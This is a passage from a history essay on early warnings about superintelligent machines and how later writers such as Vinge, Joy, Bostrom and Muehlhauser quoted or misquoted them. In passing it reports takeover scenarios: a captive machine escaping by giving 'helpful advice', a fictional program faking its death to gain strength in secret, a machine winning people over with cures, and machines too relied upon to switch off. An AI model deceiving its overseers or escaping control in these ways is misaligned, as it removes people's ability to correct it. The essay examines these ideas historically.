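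Sceptics also used *Mind Children* as evidence. In it Moravec wrote that McCarthy, when he set up his Stanford laboratory in 1963, aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, cites this as a sign of how optimistic the first researchers were. Moravec was writing 25 years later and had not been there, so his account is weaker evidence than a proposal from 1963 would be.

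### What Vinge cited and what he left out

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the technological singularity its best-known form at a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

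Vinge based his forecast of when the human era would end largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and his source for that was Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec had started comparing computers with the brain to persuade colleagues to buy bigger machines, and he used the same method in the book. Vinge's use of the book is the best-documented influence of the 1970s statements on later singularity writing.

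Vinge also reported the main objection to the calculation. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. But at the rate Moravec had assumed in the 1970s, a tenfold gain every five years, engineers would close that gap in fifty years. Vinge's "never" also depends on the assumption that hardware would stop improving because chips had become too complicated for people to design.

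Vinge's annotated list of 32 sources, in the copy headed *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, contains only one item from the 1970s, a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Vinge cited it when he imagined people living for as long as the universe could be made to last. He wrote that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but the four works he cited for this date from 1966 and 1983, and two of them are his own. He cited Minsky only for *Society of Mind* (1985), which sets out a theory of how simple parts could make up a mind. The list omits the Life article, McCorduck's history and Moravec's essays.

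Vinge knew Good's 1965 paper but left out the 1970 one, which led him into a mistake. He praised Good for capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Good had pursued them in 1970, when he described a machine that picks its own operators and a world of machines in which nobody is conscious. Vinge also remembered hearing of Good's rule to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but he could not find its source and asked his readers for help.

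A missing citation does not prove that a writer hadn't seen a text. Minsky gave his fullest warning in the 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, so Vinge must have known about it. The source list in Vinge's conference paper includes the story but doesn't mention the afterword. Perhaps he thought a conference paper needed no reference to an essay on his own fiction.

Resemblance is also poor evidence of borrowing. Two of Fredkin's images, the slave a million times smarter than its owner and the progress made in hours, have close counterparts in Vinge's paper. Vinge imagined a captive that thinks a million times faster than its masters and gets free by giving them "helpful advice". He called a superhuman "willing slave" a wonderful dream, but expected competition to favour machines with fewer restraints. He also mentioned changes that take only hours, but credited that detail to a story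 by the novelist Greg Bear, and nothing in the paper points to Fredkin.

Moravec and Vinge knew each other's work, and it is hard to tell which ideas came from whom. According to Zhurnaly, Moravec acknowledged Vinge as one of the people who had helped shape his theories. Vinge asked what would happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", a prospect Moravec had described at length in 1978, but Moravec may have discussed it with Vinge before writing about it.

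*The Universal Robot*, Moravec's paper in the same NASA proceedings, gave a slower timetable than Vinge's. Moravec expected robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, ones that learn like small mammals by 2020, ones perhaps as smart as monkeys by 2030 and ones that reason by 2040. After 2050 their successors could replace people "in every essential task", including running companies and doing research. He estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second, about ten times his figure from the 1970s and a tenth of the one he published in 1998.

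Moravec had also softened the ending. In *Today's Computers* he had called the human part of a space-going society a parasitic drag. Now he expected production to move into space and leave the Earth as a nature preserve, which the machines would pay for, so that "Meek humans would inherit the earth". Yet he also expected robot slaves to develop their own purposes as people gave them more decisions, and to become indispensable at the same time. According to *Life*, Minsky and Papert had feared much the same combination, but Moravec presented it as a natural development.

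### Kurzweil and Joy

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became the best-known promoter of the singularity, wrote mainly about its benefits. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) did not discuss the danger machines might pose to humanity. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) an imaginary reader asks whether people are risking human survival for the chance to expand their minds, and Kurzweil replies, "Yeah, basically." Like Vinge, he drew on Moravec's arithmetic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, scaled up from the retina, to help work out when computers would be powerful enough, although he preferred a higher figure.

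Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read part of Kurzweil's 1999 book before publication and was alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) recalled that a long passage about machines taking over had troubled him most. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs had killed three people.

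Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until the system was too complex for people to run. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide". This closely resembles Minsky's reply in Life about cutting off the food supply. Kaczynski also expected people to end up with the status of domestic animals, though kept by a small human elite rather than by the machines.

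He could have read Life, which anyone could buy in 1970, but he did not need it to arrive at the argument. Michie's group on Lake Como reached a similar conclusion about dependence in 1972, and they had read Good and Weizenbaum. He neither cites Life nor repeats a phrase from it, so the likeness shows only that the argument occurs readily to people who think about relying on machines.

Joy was also struck by how well Moravec's later book *Robot* supported Kaczynski. He quoted a passage that compared people to the marsupials of South America, which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

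This fills a gap in the 1978 essay, where people shrink to a tiny share of the total but need not die out. The new argument applies best to people who live on wages, because anyone who owned land or shares in a robot company would grow richer as prices rose. The outcome would then depend on ownership and taxes. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, and Joy quoted him saying so.

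Joy summed up Moravec's view as "humans clearly face extinction" and called a passage he quoted from Moravec a textbook dystopia. He cited it to show that robotics was dangerous, whereas Moravec had described much the same future in the 1970s to persuade readers not to resist it. Joy quoted Moravec fairly but disagreed with him about whether the prospect was a good one. Readers who know Moravec only from Joy's essay might think he was warning against that future.

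### Barrat and Bostrom on the pioneers

The documentary maker James Barrat drew on Good in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). An extract on Gizmodo presents Good's intelligence explosion as the first of three definitions of the singularity, and says that Good considered it "inescapable and beneficial". It also quotes Good's line about the last invention but replaces the condition that the machine be docile with an ellipsis, as Clarke had done in Playboy. The cut makes Good sound more optimistic than he was, since he had already allowed in 1965 that the machine might make the human race redundant.

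In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and criticised the founders of AI as a group. He wrote that although they expected human-level machines soon, they "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI". He added that for the most part they did not acknowledge that their work might involve risk, and that they "gave no lip service" to any safety concern about potential computer overlords.

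The first claim is hard to reconcile with what the founders said. Muehlhauser quotes Minsky as saying in 1961 that "machines may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky also considered intelligence beyond the human level in his 1966 article, as did McCarthy in his 1973 memorandum.

Bostrom's claim about risk is partly right. He was wrong that researchers gave it no lip service, since Minsky and Fredkin both raised the danger, and about half of those who answered Michie's question about a takeover acknowledged it. But Michie's attempts to hold a second conference failed, and neither Minsky nor Fredkin is known to have started any research on controlling such machines. If "serious thought" means sustained work, Bostrom was close to the truth.

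Bostrom was also less interested in old forecasts than Vinge or Kurzweil. He avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had too many meanings, and remarked that the predicted date of human-level AI had been moving a year later every year. He suggested that forecasters like to say twenty years because that is near enough to attract attention but may be about as long as the rest of their careers. By contrast, the last date in the Life forecast passed in 1978 and Minsky lived until 2016, so people could ask him about it for 38 years.

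### Muehlhauser's timeline

In March 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, posted a history of the subject under the name lukeprog. It lists new ideas from 1863 to 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe. He called the list incomplete, and he left out texts that dealt only with whether AI was possible or when it would arrive.

That rule is a good reason to omit Minsky's prediction of three to eight years, but not his remarks on control. In his entry for 1970, Muehlhauser credits Good with the warning that switching off the power might not work. Life printed a different objection from Minsky to relying on the off switch that same year. Minsky appears in the timeline only in a "see also" note, which accompanies a 1947 story about overprotective robots and refers readers to his 1984 afterword.

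Muehlhauser's list omits Fredkin, although one of his ideas would have fitted well. Under 1977, Muehlhauser listed a novel by Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a program fakes its death to grow stronger in secret and later turn on people. In 1979 McCorduck printed Fredkin's idea of a machine that wins people over with cures. In both cases, the machine gains time by deceiving people about its intentions.

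The 1988 entry in lukeprog's timeline credits Moravec's *Mind Children* with the argument that people may have to rush towards AI despite the threat, because it could protect them from other disasters. Moravec had already made that argument as a graduate student by 1978, when he called attempts to hold back the growth of culture "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". The timeline therefore dates the argument at least ten years too late, after the AI boom of the early 1980s.

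A reader commenting on the post asked whether such scholarship was worth the effort. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship and help people judge how often thinkers arrive at these conclusions independently. Judging independence requires knowing who had read or talked to whom. Minsky and Fredkin were friends, Clarke quoted both Minsky and Good in one article, and Michie gave Good's paper to his guests in Italy. Counting each of them as a separate discoverer would overstate how often people reached the idea independently.

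Another reader complained that the list was "cherry picked" because it ignored all the informed people who doubted that AI would suddenly improve itself or threaten anyone. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. The Life article mentions some such critics, computer scientists who dismissed talk of autonomous computers.

Some of the earlier statements on the list were less close to modern ideas than they look. lukeprog wrote that the mathematician John von Neumann came "very close" to the intelligence explosion in 1949, when he said that machines above a certain complexity could build machines more complex than themselves. But von Neumann was comparing machines with living things that reproduce, and complexity is not the same as intelligence. Vinge was more careful with another remark of von Neumann's, about an approaching "singularity" in human history, and noted that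 he seemed to mean ordinary technical progress.

The timeline's oldest entry raises a similar difficulty. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors" and would eventually become the inferior race, and he recommended destroying every machine. Moravec described a similar succession but recommended the opposite. However, his 1978 essay refers to biologists, engineers and films about octopuses, and does not list Butler among its references.

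Muehlhauser later found Fredkin's statements, and by 2015 he had published a post on his website called "Fredkin on AI risk in 1979", which he followed with one on Minsky. The posts appeared during a public argument about who was entitled to worry about AI. Critics had pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to them. Fredkin's job therefore mattered as much as his reasons. His statements are good evidence that someone at MIT worried in the 1970s, but weaker evidence that AI researchers in general did, since Wolfram found that Fredkin had not been central to the intellectual work of Project MAC.

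Longterm Wiki, in a copy dated March 2026, presents the Minsky post as an answer to the view that concern about AI is recent or fringe. Its notes add that Minsky's status as a pioneer "lends credibility to early risk concerns". His standing can show that the concern is old and that at least one founder took it seriously, but it adds little to the case that he was right, which has to rest on his arguments.

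### The two halves of the Minsky quotation

People who doubt AI forecasts and people who worry about AI have both quoted Minsky's interview, but usually different parts of it. The sceptics quote the three-to-eight-year forecast. The *Marvin Minsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI's archive of failed predictions, online by July 2026, lists the forecast with a predicted arrival of 1978 and the status "Closed". It omits his remarks about control and his denial that he made the forecast.

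The entry also says the prediction "relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI", meaning programs built from explicit rules and statements, and failed because that approach stalled. Minsky did work on such programs, so this is a reasonable guess at what he would have relied on, but Darrach's article in Life gave the dates without any method behind them. The explanation makes an offhand remark, if Minsky made it at all, look like a considered research forecast.

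Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a timeline online by August 2026, lists Minsky alongside much more recent forecasters. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 called for an end to the training of radiologists, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had said that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. According to the timeline, a missed deadline does not show whether the technology will arrive later. Amodei's case illustrates this, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

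Keenable is less convincing when it links Minsky's failed forecast to a pattern of disappointment that contributed to the collapse of interest in AI in the late 1980s. Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job, and had little to do with machines as intelligent as people. Investors could have been disappointed in expert systems without knowing about the Life article.

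*This week in The History of AI*, an undated web column, quotes both the interview's forecast and its remark that the machines might keep people as pets, which the column calls a warning. It also describes Shakey as "Shakey the Dog". One copy of the column starts the quotation "In three to eight years", while another keeps the magazine's wording, "In from three to eight years". The first copy alters the quotation but not its meaning.

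The quotation website Quotewise makes larger changes by cutting text. It joins the forecast, the line about never regaining control, the remark about pets and the warning to the Pentagon into one speech, with ellipses between them. In the article, several pages separate the forecast from the lines about control, and those pages contain most of the reasoning about dependence. Without them, Minsky seems to predict that a machine due by 1978 would seize power soon afterwards.

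Writers sometimes quote the forecast and the remark about pets together, but this does not restore the original argument. Singularity writers and sceptics have also each picked a line with weak evidence behind it. The forecast is the remark Minsky is least likely to have made as printed, and the one about pets may have been a joke that was going round MIT.

Singularity writers and sceptics both had better quotations available. A sceptic could use Minsky's written forecast of 1967 that artificial intelligence would be largely achieved within a generation. Someone worried about control could use the 1984 afterword. These are less vivid than the quotations in Life, but they don't depend on Darrach's notes.

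An exact quotation can also mislead. Muehlhauser gives the example of Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a prediction of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face work with others. He was asking which work would be cheaper to automate, and he thought people would still do a good deal of the work.

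In a piece published in September 2016, Muehlhauser treated the Life forecast in the same way. He introduced it as a commonly cited example of early hype, quoted it at length along with other researchers' doubts, and then set out Minsky's denial and several of Darrach's errors. Ten years later, the archive of failed predictions still gave the forecast's source as "Interview Life Magazine" and did not mention the dispute.
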